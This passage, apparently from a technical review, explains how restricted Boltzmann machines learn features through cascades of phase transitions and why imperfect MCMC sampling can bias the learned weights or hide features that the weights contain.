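The u_α are mutually perpendicular unit vectors over the visible units, and the q_α are mutually perpendicular unit vectors over the hidden units. The singular value σ_α ≥ 0 is the strength with which W connects u_α and q_α, and σ_1 is the largest singular value.

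This is safer than reading the columns of W one by one, because rotating a set of Gaussian hidden units changes the q_α but not the u_α or the σ_α. Take the two correlated patterns of the previous section, with N = 1000, κ = 0.4 and β = 2. Every student that fits these data perfectly has

WWᵀ = (2/N)(ξ¹ξ¹ᵀ + ξ²ξ²ᵀ) = (4/N)(η¹η¹ᵀ + η²η²ᵀ)

Its visible singular vectors therefore point along η¹ and η², and its squared singular values are 4 × 700/1000 = 2.8 and 4 × 300/1000 = 1.2. These are the effective inverse temperatures of the two blocks. The decomposition gives only the principal directions, so one has to look at where the samples cluster to find the patterns.

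The first measurement is the overlap between u_α and the matching principal direction of the data. The baseline is about 0.03 for 1,000 variables, which is the overlap between two unrelated unit vectors. The singular values also have a baseline, because those of a random matrix already spread over a band. If W has 784 rows and 400 columns of random numbers with standard deviation 0.01, its singular values run from about 0.08 to 0.48. A feature starts to show when a singular value leaves this band.

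Another measurement concerns the samples. Project each sample v on u_α to get m_α = u_α·v/√N, and compute

χ_α = N ( ⟨m_α²⟩ − ⟨m_α⟩² )

Physicists call the variance of the samples along u_α the susceptibility. Up to a factor for the temperature, it also gives how far the samples would shift if a small extra term in the energy favoured that direction. Independent ±1 spins have a susceptibility of 1. In a single-pattern network of strength K below 1, the susceptibility along the pattern is 1/(1 − K), the variance from the previous section, which is 10 at K = 0.9 and 100 at K = 0.99. It diverges at the transition, so a steep rise indicates that the samples are about to condense.

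Bachtis and colleagues took these measurements on 1,000 checkpoints spaced evenly in the logarithm of training time. They ran 1,000 independent sampling chains on the least trained checkpoint, then started the chains on each later checkpoint from the final states of the previous one. They then repeated the procedure backwards from the most trained checkpoint, where every chain started in the same cluster. The two runs agreed around the transitions, which is good evidence that the measured susceptibilities reflect the model rather than the chains' starting states.

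### One pattern

For the single-pattern data and a student with one Gaussian hidden unit, the whole course of training follows from a short calculation. Bachtis and colleagues give the hidden unit a variance of 1/N, so that the weights are of order 1 instead of 1/√N. The student's distribution is then

p(v) ∝ exp( (Σ_i w_i v_i)² / 2N )

and the strength K is the mean squared weight, (1/N) Σ_i w_i². To compare with the singular values above, divide the weights by √N.

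Given the visible units, the hidden unit has an average value of (1/N) Σ_j w_j v_j. Putting this into the learning rule gives

dw_i/dt = (1/N) Σ_j w_j ( ⟨v_i v_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i v_j⟩_model )

Time t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. In the data, the average of v_i v_j for two different spins is m²ξ_iξ_j, where m = tanh(βm). In the model it is only of order 1/N as long as K is below 1, so the negative phase is negligible early on. What remains is

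dw_i/dt = m² ξ_i · (1/N) Σ_j ξ_j w_j

The right-hand side is a multiple of ξ_i, so the weight vector can only move along the pattern. Let U = (1/√N) Σ_i ξ_i w_i be its projection on the pattern. Multiplying both sides by ξ_i/√N and summing over i gives

dU/dt = m² U, and so U(t) = U(0) exp(m² t)

The growth is exponential because the gradient is proportional to the hidden unit's response to the pattern, and that response is proportional to U. The unit therefore learns the pattern slowly while its response is weak.

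The transition comes when the mean squared weight reaches 1. If nearly all of the weight vector lies along the pattern by then, U² = N. With β = 1.5, m² is 0.737. For N = 1000 and a starting projection of 0.1, the transition is at

t = ln(√1000 / 0.1) / 0.737 = 5.756 / 0.737 ≈ 7.8

A projection of 0.1 is typical of random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. For this starting projection, the theory gives the following values before the transition.

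| Time | Projection U | Mean squared weight | Overlap of weights with pattern | Variance of samples along pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.014 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 0.080 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 17.4 | 0.313 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| 7.5 | 25.2 | 0.644 | 0.99 | 2.78 |

At t = 6 the weights have almost finished turning towards the pattern, but their norm is still too small to make the samples condense, so the samples are nearly indistinguishable from random spins. Tracking only the samples would therefore miss what the model has learned, and tracking only the overlap would miss that the weights still have to grow.

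Above K = 1 the negative phase starts to matter. Suppose the weights are fully aligned, w_i = wξ_i, and let s be the overlap of the model's samples with the pattern. It obeys s = tanh(w²s), the equation for a single-pattern network of strength w², and the learning rule becomes

dw/dt = w (m² − s²)

Training stops when the samples overlap with the pattern as much as the data do (s = m). This requires w² = β, so the weights end at √1.5 ≈ 1.22. The samples change abruptly after the transition. In the numerical solution, s rises from 0 to 0.5 within about 0.1 units of time, while the weights grow by only 5%, and then takes roughly another 0.5 units to reach 0.8. These figures hold for very large N. With 1,000 spins the change is less sharp, because chance produces overlaps of about 0.2 at K = 1.

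The part of the weight vector perpendicular to the pattern stays constant until the transition, when the negative phase begins to remove it. Bachtis and colleagues compared the theory with simulated training at several temperatures, sizes and learning rates. The exponential fitted well, using the growth rate from the theory without adjusting it to the data.

They also solved a version with ±1 hidden units. Such a machine has to spread a pattern over many hidden units, as explained in the previous section, so they let αN hidden units share one weight vector. The projection then grows as exp(m²t/α) until it saturates. In a simulation with 900 visible and 400 hidden units, events followed the same order as with a single Gaussian unit: the leading singular vector aligned with the pattern, then its singular value grew, and the samples condensed as that value passed 1.

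### Two correlated patterns

A second pattern adds a second direction with its own growth rate. With two hidden units, each weight vector follows the same rule as before, but the average of v_i v_j over the data is now

r² η¹_i η¹_j + p² η²_i η²_j

where r and p are the degrees to which the two blocks of spins follow their halves of the construction (0.992 and 0.659 at β = 2). The projection of each weight vector on η¹ grows at the rate r²(1 + κ)/2, and the projection on η² grows at the rate p²(1 − κ)/2. For large N these rates are the variances of the data along the two directions, divided by N.

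In the low-temperature limit r and p are both 1, so for κ = 0.4 the rates are 0.7 and 0.3. A direction condenses when the squared projections on it, summed over the two hidden units, reach N. If the sum starts at 1 for both directions and N = 1000, the transition times are

t_I = ln(1000) / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 4.9 and t_II = ln(1000) / (2 × 0.3) ≈ 11.5

At t_I the samples split into two clusters along ±η¹. In each cluster the first 700 spins are ordered and the last 300 are still random. The model has learned what ξ¹ and ξ² have in common but does not yet distinguish them. Both of its weight vectors lie almost entirely along η¹, with small but growing components along η². At t_II the last 300 spins also order, and each cluster splits in two. The cluster around η¹ splits into clusters at η¹ + η² = ξ¹ and η¹ − η² = ξ², and the cluster around −η¹ splits into clusters at −ξ¹ and −ξ². Someone who stopped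 training at t = 8 would find only two clusters and might wrongly conclude that the model cannot separate the patterns.

Temperature affects the second transition time much more than the first. At β = 2 the first transition hardly moves, to 5.0, but the second is delayed to 26.5, because the weaker block follows its half of the construction much less reliably. System size matters less, since a million spins instead of a thousand would only double both times. With κ = 0 the two rates are equal and both transitions occur at 6.9, so there is no cascade unless the random starting weights happen to favour one direction. The starting weights also shift the times when κ is positive. Halving the starting projection on a direction delays its transition by 1.0 if the rate is 0.7 and by 2.3 if it is 0.3. These delays are too small to reverse the order here, but they could reverse it for two directions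 with similar variances.

Bachtis and colleagues first assume a symmetric start for the exact description between t_I and t_II, so that the two weight vectors have equal components along η¹ and opposite components along η². They then argue that a general start leads to the same instability. In their simulation, the singular values of W crossed the threshold (1 in the units used) at the predicted times. With more than two patterns, they expect the process to continue from coarse groups to finer ones until the model has separated all the patterns.

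### Steps without a transition

A plot of singular values that rise one after another looks like a cascade of phase transitions, but a network with no phase transition at all can produce the same plot. The simplest case is an RBM with Gaussian units in both layers, which Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2017), in *Spectral Dynamics of Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, call a linear RBM. For unit variances, and once the singular vectors have lined up with the principal directions, each singular value obeys

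dσ/dt = σ ( V − 1/(1 − σ²) )

where V is the variance of the data along that direction. A small σ grows at the rate V − 1, so the directions with the largest variance emerge first and those with a variance of 1 or less never emerge. The growth stops at σ² = 1 − 1/V, where the model's own variance along the direction, 1/(1 − σ²), equals V. A planted direction with V = 2 ends at σ² = 0.5. However large V becomes, σ stays below 1 and the samples remain a single cloud. The linear RBM learns in steps and never condenses.

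The same kind of growth appears in networks that are not energy-based. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks that map an input to an output through two or more layers with no nonlinearity between them. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its training is not simple, because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the others. With two layers of weights and suitably preprocessed inputs, the correlations between inputs and outputs split into independent directions of strength s. If the network represents one of these directions with strength a, which is the product of the two layers' weights along it, then

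da/dt = 2a (s − a)

in units where the learning rate is 1. The solution is an S-shaped curve with a long plateau, a fast rise and a second plateau at a = s. Starting from a = 0.001, a direction with s = 0.7 is half learned at t = 4.7 and one with s = 0.3 at t = 9.5. These times are close to those of the two-pattern RBM. In both networks the growth is proportional to what the network has already learned, which produces the long wait, and the strength of the direction in the data sets the order.

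Growth ends differently in the deep linear network and the RBM. In the deep linear network, the gap s − a closes gradually, and the rise from 10% to 90% of the final value takes 3.1 units of time for s = 0.7. Adding more units to the network does not make the curve steeper, and a smaller starting value only delays it. In the RBM, the negative phase is negligible until K = 1 and then grows rapidly because the model's samples have changed. This change is a phase transition, so it becomes sharper as N increases.

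With only one layer of weights, even the plateau disappears. *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (2025) studies linear denoisers, which are single matrices trained to remove noise from data. It reports that each matrix entry approaches its best value exponentially, at a rate that increases with the variance of the data along the corresponding direction. Directions with more variance are still learned first, but each improves fastest at the start of training. Learning in order of variance is therefore common to all these models, while the plateaus come from the multiplication of weights and condensation requires something more.

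The order also appears in larger generative models. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) trained diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, and tracked the variance of the generated images along each principal direction during training. The time a direction took to emerge followed a power law in its target variance when the analysis excluded a middle range where the fit was unstable.

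Saxe and colleagues found that a network with a nonlinear hidden layer had almost the same learning curves as their linear network on an artificial task with tree-like categories. They warned that this probably depends on the task. So when an RBM is trained on real data, singular values that rise in steps are weak evidence of a phase transition unless there is also evidence about the samples and about what happens as the system grows.

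### Genomes, digits and faces

Bachtis and colleagues looked for that evidence in RBMs with 0/1 units in both layers, trained on three real datasets. The first records the presence or absence of mutations in 805 genes for people from around the world. The others are MNIST and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, used here in black and white at 128 by 128 pixels.

The theory gives a number to test. Suppose W has a single important singular value σ, and the units are ±1. Summing over the hidden units contributes Σ_a log cosh(σ√N m q_a) to the log-probability, where m is the projection of the visible units on u and q_a is entry a of the hidden singular vector. For small m, log cosh(x) is about x²/2, and since the squares of the q_a add up to 1, the sum is Nσ²m²/2. This is the single-pattern network with β = σ², so the transition should come at σ = 1. Rewriting the model for 0/1 units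 multiplies every weight by 4 and changes the biases, which moves the predicted threshold to 4. The susceptibility on the way there should be

χ = 4 / (σ_c² − σ²)

where σ_c is the threshold. With σ_c = 4 this starts at 0.25, the variance of a fair 0/1 variable, and reaches about 1.1 at σ = 3.5 and 5.1 at σ = 3.9.

On the genome data, the singular values rose suddenly, one after another, and for a while the first two singular vectors matched the first two principal directions. Early samples formed one featureless cloud. This cloud split in two as the first singular value passed roughly 4, and split again along the second direction when the second singular value grew. The real data, plotted along the same directions, form several widely separated clusters that correspond to people's continental origins.

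The fitted thresholds were 4 for CelebA, 4.45 for MNIST and 5.25 for the genome data. Bachtis and colleagues had expected values somewhat above 4, because the calculation leaves out the biases, which partly counteract condensation. The deviations are larger in terms of the effective inverse temperature, σ²/16, with the genome model condensing at 1.72 where the simple theory gives 1. The biases could plausibly explain this, but nobody has computed 5.25 from them. The measured susceptibility is stronger evidence for the theory, because in MNIST it followed the formula over several orders of magnitude with σ_c as the only adjustable parameter.

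To check that the change sharpens with size, Bachtis and colleagues trained further RBMs on enlarged and reduced versions of the data. The theory of single-pattern networks predicts

χ = √N φ( √N |β − β_c| )

where β_c is the effective inverse temperature at the threshold, φ is the same function for every size, and N now stands for the geometric mean of the numbers of visible and hidden units. If this is right, plotting χ/√N against √N(β − β_c) should put the results for all sizes on one curve. Physicists call this test finite-size scaling. The smallest MNIST model had 196 visible and 250 hidden units, and the largest had 3,136 and 4,000. The geometric mean is 16 times as large in the second, so its susceptibility should rise four times as high within a range four times as narrow. The curves did fall together near the transition, best for the largest sizes, and the tests on CelebA and the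 genome data gave similar results.

One weakness of the design is that resizing adds pixels but no new images, so the sample ratio falls as N grows. The experiment therefore changes both N and the sample ratio, contrary to the advice in the previous section. A falling sample ratio seems unlikely to produce exactly the predicted scaling in three datasets, but a test on synthetic data with a fixed ratio would settle whether it does.

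Another test checks directly for separate clusters. In the CelebA model, Bachtis and colleagues added a term −h Σ_i u_i v_i to the energy, which favours one side of the leading direction u. They slowly raised h, lowered it to the opposite value and brought it back to zero. Past the transition, the samples stayed on their side even after h had changed sign, and then jumped across. This lag, called hysteresis, also occurs in magnets when the field is reversed. If the samples still formed a single cloud, they would follow h smoothly, without the lag.

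The evidence for the later transitions is thinner. The susceptibilities along the first ten directions of the MNIST model all rose in much the same way as their singular values approached 4, with slightly different thresholds. Finite-size scaling, however, was a test of the first transition only. Most models in the study used 100 sampling steps per weight update. With ten steps and two cheaper ways of starting the chains, the timing changed and the susceptibilities often became less clear, but the cascade itself remained. (Sampling also slows down sharply near each transition, a problem for the next section.)

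### After the principal directions

In the genome experiment, the singular vectors matched the principal directions only temporarily, and the overlaps fell again later in training. Bachtis and colleagues explain that the machine learns better ways of encoding the data, and they call the temporary match a limitation of current theory.

Decelle and colleagues had seen the same thing on MNIST. After one pass through the training images, the first ten singular vectors of their RBM looked like the principal directions. After ten passes they were visibly deformed. The linear theory predicted from the variances that about 50 of the 400 singular values would grow and the rest would shrink. After long training the dividing line was near 250, so most of the directions the trained model used were ones the theory had predicted would shrink.

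The learning rule suggests why. While the weights are small, a ±1 hidden unit responds in proportion to its input, so the positive phase depends only on the covariance of the data. Once the weights are large, the response levels off and the gradient also depends on averages of products of four or more variables, which can pull the weights away from the principal directions. With Gaussian hidden units, the response stays proportional to the input, which is why the perfect student of the two-pattern data keeps η¹ and η² as its singular vectors throughout training. How much a binary machine gains from being able to leave the principal directions depends on the data and the type of hidden unit. Di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, conclude that strong higher-order interactions are rare and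 hard to learn with most of the usual types of hidden unit.

In the linear stage each singular value grows independently, but *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Related Learning Dynamics* (Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner, 2018) shows that the selected directions later interact, until the model's condensation along them matches that of the data. The distribution of entries in a model's singular vectors determines whether it can have stable clusters that combine several directions. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution, only the direction with the largest singular value supports stable clusters. If extreme entries are rarer than in a Gaussian, combinations can be stable as well. A model of MNIST needs many clusters, which may be another reason its singular vectors change shape, although the experiment does not establish this.

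Tulinski and colleagues carried the theory past early training for the spherical Boltzmann machine, at the price of a model that can learn only the covariance. Their training includes weight decay of strength γ, which constantly pulls the couplings towards zero, and random noise, which shrinks as a parameter η grows. The noise gives the coupling matrix a band of meaningless eigenvalues. If c is the variance of the data along a principal direction, suitably scaled, the corresponding eigenvalue leaves the band at the time

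t = −(2/γ) ln( 1 − (1/c) √(γ/η) )

For γ = 0.5 and η = 2, a direction with c = 2 emerges at t = 1.15 and one with c = 1 at t = 2.77. A direction with c = 0.4 never emerges, because the logarithm has no real value when c is below √(γ/η) = 0.5. When a direction emerges from the band, the couplings align with the data, but the samples do not necessarily condense. If the weight decay is too strong, training can end with aligned couplings but samples that show little alignment, a state that is only temporary at t = 6 in the one-pattern table.

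When several directions condense in this model, their eigenvalues become equal, because samples on a sphere would otherwise gather only along the direction with the largest eigenvalue. Decelle and colleagues found something similar in the MNIST model, where the largest singular values were closer to equal than those of the data. They suspected that this helps the model give many different digit shapes similar probabilities.

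Tulinski and colleagues also found that overlaps can fall because training uses too few sampling steps per update. In their runs, the leading eigenvalue then grew too large, and its eigenvector at first matched the data but later turned away. They saw the same rise and decline in small RBMs with slow sampling. A spherical machine has nothing to learn beyond the principal directions, so the decline in its overlaps cannot come from finding a better encoding. A researcher who sees overlaps fall late in training should therefore repeat the run with more sampling steps before concluding that the model has found new features.

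The transitions can also be described by how the hidden units' weights differ from one another. According to Thériault, the first transition in an RBM typically produces a weight matrix of rank one, which means that all hidden units have learned the same direction. At the second, the hidden units begin to differ. In the two-pattern example, both weight vectors lie along η¹ after t_I and separate along η² at t_II. Thériault adds that later transitions are harder to interpret in this way.

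Between t_I and t_II, the RBM with two hidden units behaves much like a fully trained RBM with one. Thériault and Tantari (2025), in *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, prove a related result for a dense associative memory, a generalised Hopfield network whose steeper energy function lets it store many more patterns. The weights that a small network of this type learns are also an unstable stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) for a larger network. The larger network can stay near this point for a long time before its extra hidden units separate and the fit improves again. Saxe and colleagues describe the same landscape for deep linear networks, where every stationary point except the best solution is unstable. Thériault and Tantari used their result to train a small network first and add hidden units step by step, which greatly reduced the computation needed for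 training.

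## Checking that samples reflect what the weights learned

The learning curves in the previous section assume an exact negative phase. In practice, researchers estimate it from samples, which they also use to judge what a trained model has learned. If the sampler has not reached the model's distribution, the gradient is biased and training leads to the wrong weights. Even with a perfect sampler, the weights may encode a feature too weakly for it to appear in the samples.

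### Estimating the negative phase

To sample from an RBM, one draws all the hidden units given the visible units, then all the visible units given the hidden ones. Gibbs sampling repeats this step to produce a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. After enough steps, the chain's states follow the model's distribution regardless of where the chain started. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time.

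Each step takes little compute because the units within a layer do not interact. In a semi-restricted machine, the visible units do interact, so they cannot all be sampled at once. Kubo and Goto therefore trained theirs with a sampler that does not use Markov chains and can run in parallel.

Waiting for the chains to mix after every weight update would take far too long, so researchers stop them early. The common methods differ in where the chains start. In contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, they start at the training examples in the current batch and run for a few steps. In persistent contrastive divergence, which Tieleman proposed in 2008, each chain continues from where it was at the previous update. A third option is to start every chain from random noise and run it for a small, fixed number of steps.

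Contrastive divergence can miss errors in the model's distribution because its chains stay close to the data. Suppose that 75% of the examples in a two-pattern dataset lie near ±ξ¹ and 25% near ±ξ², but the current model would generate each pattern half the time. Chains that start at the examples stay in their clusters during their few steps, so the samples are also split 75 to 25. The positive and negative phases then agree, and training barely corrects the error. Training also doesn't raise the energy of a cluster that the model has formed far from the data, because no chain reaches it. Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Training and Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, report that the method yields models whose long-run samples are poor.

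Persistent chains can leave the data and find clusters away from it. They work well when the weights change little over the mixing time, because the chains then stay close to the model's distribution as it changes. Béreux and colleagues compare this to slow cooling. The method often fails on data with well-separated clusters, because the chains cannot redistribute among them as the model changes.

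### Why chains slow down at a transition

For the RBM with one Gaussian hidden unit, the mixing time can be calculated directly. Suppose the weights lie along the pattern ξ with strength K, and the current state has a small overlap m with the pattern. The hidden unit then has an average value of √(KN) m, which gives each visible spin an average value of Km times its entry in the pattern. One Gibbs step therefore multiplies the expected overlap by K, so after k steps the chain retains a fraction K^k of its initial overlap.

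Samples stay correlated with the starting state for about 1/(1 − K) steps, which is 10 at K = 0.9 and 100 at K = 0.99. The susceptibility in the previous section has the same expression, so both diverge at K = 1. Physicists call the growing delay near this point critical slowing down. In a finite system the delay peaks at order √N steps, so the peak is higher in larger models.

Training crosses this region quickly. In the one-pattern example with β = 1.5, K grows from 0.9 to 1.1 in about 0.14 units of training time, or about 14 weight updates at a learning rate of 0.01. A persistent chain that advances one step per update therefore has only about 14 steps to adjust. The model's distribution has already condensed, but the chain's samples still look much like random spins, so the negative phase is too weak and the weights grow too far.

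Above the transition, the chain quickly settles near ξ or −ξ but is slow to move between them, because it has to pass through very unlikely states that have almost no overlap with either pattern. At K = 1.5, these states are less likely than those near the patterns by a factor of about exp(0.115N). This factor is around 100,000 for N = 100 and around 10^50 for N = 1000, where the chain will in practice never cross.

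This doesn't harm training in the one-pattern model, because reversing every spin leaves each product v_i v_j unchanged. It does harm training with two patterns, because the product of a spin from the first block and a spin from the second has opposite signs near ξ¹ and near ξ², so the negative phase depends on how many chains are in each cluster. Those numbers were fixed around the time the clusters separated and may no longer match the model's distribution.

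Béreux and colleagues note that running more steps is enough to train good RBMs on ordinary image collections such as the full MNIST. The problem is worst for strongly clustered data, such as human genomes or images of only the digits 0 and 1. A planted-pattern dataset well above its threshold is also strongly clustered, even though its structure is much simpler than that of photographs.

### What short chains do to the weights

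*Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models* (Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues, 2023) analyzes training in which the chains always start from the same random distribution and stop too early. (MCMC stands for Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is sampling with Markov chains.) The paper proves that if such training settles down, the model reproduces the averages of the training data that its gradient compares, but only in samples produced exactly as in training, with the same starting distribution, update rule and number of steps. The model's own distribution p(x) can be very different from the distribution of those samples.

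One of their solvable examples is a Gaussian model, and a single variable is enough to see the effect. Let the energy be Jx²/2, so that the model's true variance is 1/J. The sampler is Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves x a little downhill in energy and adds noise. If x starts with variance v_0, its variance after sampling time k is

⟨x²⟩_k = v_0 exp(−2Jk) + (1/J)(1 − exp(−2Jk))

Training adjusts J until this equals the data variance. With a data variance of 4 and v_0 = 1, solving the equation for three sampling times gives the following.

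| Sampling time in training | Learned J | Variance of samples after that time | True variance of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.096 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.249 | 4.0 | 4.02 |

The correct J is 0.25. Samples from the first model have the right variance after a time of 2, but their variance grows to 6.0 after a time of 4 and 9.0 after a time of 10. The model's J is too small by more than a factor of two because it compensates for the samples having too little time to spread out during training. If k is below (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, no positive J gives the right variance and training diverges. Agoritsas and colleagues also found that short chains save less computation than they seem to, since training takes longer to converge when k is small.

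Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. Agoritsas and colleagues cite several experiments in which deliberately short chains produced very good images. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, one of the studies behind this approach, starts from the problem that running chains to convergence may be impractical when the energy has many separate minima, as it usually does for natural images. But a researcher studying feature learning wants to read the features from the weights, and weights trained with short chains describe both the data and the sampler.

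A test on two-dimensional toy data in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) shows the same thing. The learned energy closely matched the true distribution when the chains converged, but not when they didn't, even though the samples used in training still reproduced that distribution. Seoane, who co-wrote both the paper on non-convergent sampling and the one on fast training, lists the symptoms of non-convergence in lecture slides. Samples resemble the data when they are generated with the same procedure as in training, but long runs give biased samples with little variety, and the chains become extremely slow.

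### Starting past the first transitions

The first transitions correspond to the principal directions of the data, which can be computed before training. Béreux and colleagues use this to skip the slow chains. They first fit an RBM whose weight matrix has only a few singular vectors, fixed to the leading principal directions. Finding its remaining parameters is a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor solution. They then continue with ordinary training.

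The low-rank model is easy to sample because the probability of a state depends only on its projections on a few directions. The single-pattern network shows why. The probability of a state depends only on the number n of spins that agree with the pattern, and summing over all states with the same n gives

P(n) ∝ (N choose n) exp(KNm²/2), with m = 2n/N − 1

For N = 1000 this is a list of 1,001 numbers. To generate a sample, one uses the list to draw n, picks n spins at random to agree with the pattern, and sets the rest to disagree. Each sample is independent of the last, however high the barrier between ξ and −ξ. The list also gives the partition function exactly. With several directions the list becomes a grid whose size grows quickly with the number of directions, so the method is limited to a few directions.

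Béreux and colleagues report that on very clustered data, this pre-training greatly improved the final models with a very similar amount of computation, and the models captured clusters that standard training tends to lose. Their data included genomes, the digits 0 and 1, configurations of the Ising model and an artificial dataset. The gain should be smaller for data like CelebA, which forms one compact cloud. Pre-training also removes the early part of the cascade, since principal component analysis has already found the directions that the network would otherwise have to learn. It is therefore useful for getting a reliable model of clustered data, but poorly suited to studying how the first features emerge.

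They use the course of training in two further ways. The change in the partition function between neighbouring checkpoints 1 and 2 is

Z_2 / Z_1 = ⟨exp(E_1(v) − E_2(v))⟩_1

where the average is over samples from checkpoint 1. If the checkpoints are close enough, a modest number of samples gives this ratio accurately. Multiplying the ratios together, starting from the exact value for the low-rank model, gives the likelihood during training. Béreux and colleagues found this more accurate than costlier methods in cases where they could check it.

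Their new sampling method, parallel trajectory tempering, runs chains for several checkpoints at once and occasionally swaps the states of two neighbours. If checkpoint 1 holds v_1 and checkpoint 2 holds v_2, the swap happens with probability

min(1, exp(E_1(v_1) + E_2(v_2) − E_1(v_2) − E_2(v_1)))

A state can thus move back to an early checkpoint, where the clusters have not yet separated, and return in a different cluster. Parallel tempering, an older method, swaps states between copies of one model at different temperatures. But clusters can vanish abruptly as a trained model is heated, and swaps between neighbouring copies then rarely succeed. During training, the clusters separate gradually. In tests by Béreux and colleagues, the new method sampled faster than parallel tempering and a more recent competitor.

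### Features that perfect samples do not show

Suppose now that sampling is exact. The spherical Boltzmann machine, which has the energy −½xᵀWx and data points of squared length N, shows that the weights and the samples can still disagree. Tulinski and colleagues train it with the rule

dW/dt = ½ ( C − (M/N) ⟨xxᵀ⟩_model ) − (γ/2) W + noise

where M is the number of examples and C is the sum of xxᵀ over them, divided by N. As before, γ is the strength of the weight decay. The inverse learning temperature η sets the noise, whose variance is proportional to 1/(ηN). Training at η = 1 draws W from the Bayesian posterior, and as η grows without limit it finds the single most probable W.

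The simplest case to calculate is a single training example, where C has one nonzero eigenvalue, c = 1, and its eigenvector is the example itself. Tulinski and colleagues show that the same equations describe large datasets with a few dominant directions, after rescaling γ, η and time.

Let u be the overlap between the leading eigenvector of W and the data direction, and let h be the overlap between a typical sample and that eigenvector. The overlap between a typical sample and the data direction is then hu, up to sign. In the limit of large N, u and h can each be zero or nonzero, which gives four phases.

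| Weights aligned with data (u)? | Samples condensed (h)? | Condition for c = 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | γ above both η and 1/η | η = 2, γ = 3 |
| Yes | No | γ between 1 and η | η = 2, γ = 1.2 |
| Yes | Yes | γ below both 1 and η | η = 2, γ = 0.5 |
| No | Yes | γ between η and 1/η | η = 0.5, γ = 1 |

Take η = 2 and γ = 1.2. If the samples have not condensed, they have only a small component along any one direction, so the negative phase is negligible. Without noise, the weights would settle where the data term balances the decay, at W = C/γ, which has a single eigenvalue c/γ = 0.833. The noise adds a random matrix whose eigenvalues fill a band, called the bulk, with its upper edge at

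2/√(γη) = 2/√2.4 = 1.291

A standard result on random matrices states that adding a planted direction of strength c/γ to such a matrix pushes one eigenvalue out of the bulk if c/γ exceeds 1/√(γη), which is 0.645 here. That eigenvalue is

λ_1 = c/γ + 1/(ηc) = 0.833 + 0.5 = 1.333

and its eigenvector has a squared overlap with the data direction of

u² = 1 − γ/(ηc²) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

So u = 0.63, far above chance for a large system. The weights have learned the feature.

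Whether the samples show the feature depends on the constraint that they lie on a sphere. For large N, samples behave like Gaussian vectors with variance 1/(μ − λ_j) along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_j, where μ is larger than every eigenvalue and is chosen so that the variances add up to N. As μ falls towards the largest eigenvalue, λ_1 = 1.333, the variances in the bulk grow and their sum approaches (γ/c)N = 1.2N. Because this limit exceeds N, the variances already add up to N while μ is above λ_1, at 1.417. The variance along the leading eigenvector is then 1/(1.417 − 1.333) = 12. This is only 1.2% of a sample's squared length for N = 1000 and 0.12% for N = 10,000, so the feature is almost absent from the samples even though the weights contain it.

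Changing the temperature of the trained model can bring it out. Sampling at inverse temperature β multiplies every coupling by β and so divides every variance by β. The bulk can now hold at most 1.2N/β. If β is greater than 1.2, this is less than N, and the remaining length has to go into the leading direction:

h² = 1 − 1.2/β

At β = 1.5 this gives h² = 0.2, and the samples have an overlap of √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28 with the data direction. At β = 2 the overlap is 0.40. The overlap cannot exceed u = 0.63, because changing the temperature rescales the eigenvalues without rotating the eigenvectors. For very large β, all samples lie close to the leading eigenvector or its negative.

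Raising β to bring out the feature does not always improve the model. Tulinski and colleagues measure quality by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a teacher with one planted direction of strength ω, which condenses when ω exceeds 1. For a student trained on two examples that is aligned but not condensed, raising β above 1 helps only if η is greater than ω²/(2(ω − 1)²), which is 2 when ω = 2. With more noise in the weights, the best β is below 1, because the harm from the random part of W outweighs the benefit from the feature. They also find that the student's quality can worsen and then improve as γ increases, and that η = 1 is not always best.

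The last row of the table is the reverse case. At η = 0.5 and γ = 1, the planted strength is 1, but it would have to be at least 1.41 to stand out from the noise, so the leading eigenvector is unrelated to the data. The bulk can hold only √(γη) N = 0.71N, so samples condense on the leading eigenvector with h² = 0.29. Each sample then has an overlap of about 0.54 with that eigenvector, and someone who looked only at the samples would see strong clustering and might mistake it for a learned feature. Here the best β is always below 1 and low enough to remove the condensation.

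The derivation of the phases is heuristic and keeps only the leading terms for large N, although Tulinski and colleagues proved that the resulting equations have a unique solution. They also simulated models with two data directions and up to 256 variables. With 256 variables, the eigenvalues were within 6.5% of the theory, and the share of the samples' squared length along the leading directions was within 0.05 of the predicted value. The changes between phases were gradual, as expected in a small system.

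### When the sampler cannot keep up

The phases above assume that the negative phase is exact. Tulinski and colleagues also solved training with one persistent chain, where the sampling rate ν is the amount of sampling time per unit of training time. In an RBM, the number of Gibbs steps per update and the learning rate determine ν.

Each weight update raises the energy around the chain's current state, and the effect fades only over a training time of about 2/γ. A fast chain visits many states in that time, so the updates average over the model's distribution. A slow chain is still near the state whose energy the updates have just raised, so they push it away before it has sampled that region properly.

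If the chain runs below a critical rate, it never condenses on the data direction, and training settles in a state where the chain has zero overlap with the data, even though a correctly trained model would generate the feature. For c = 1 and very large η, this happens only for γ between about 0.84 and 1. The critical rate grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and for γ below that range the chain condenses at any rate. Outside the range, a slow chain still biases the final weights, but less drastically.

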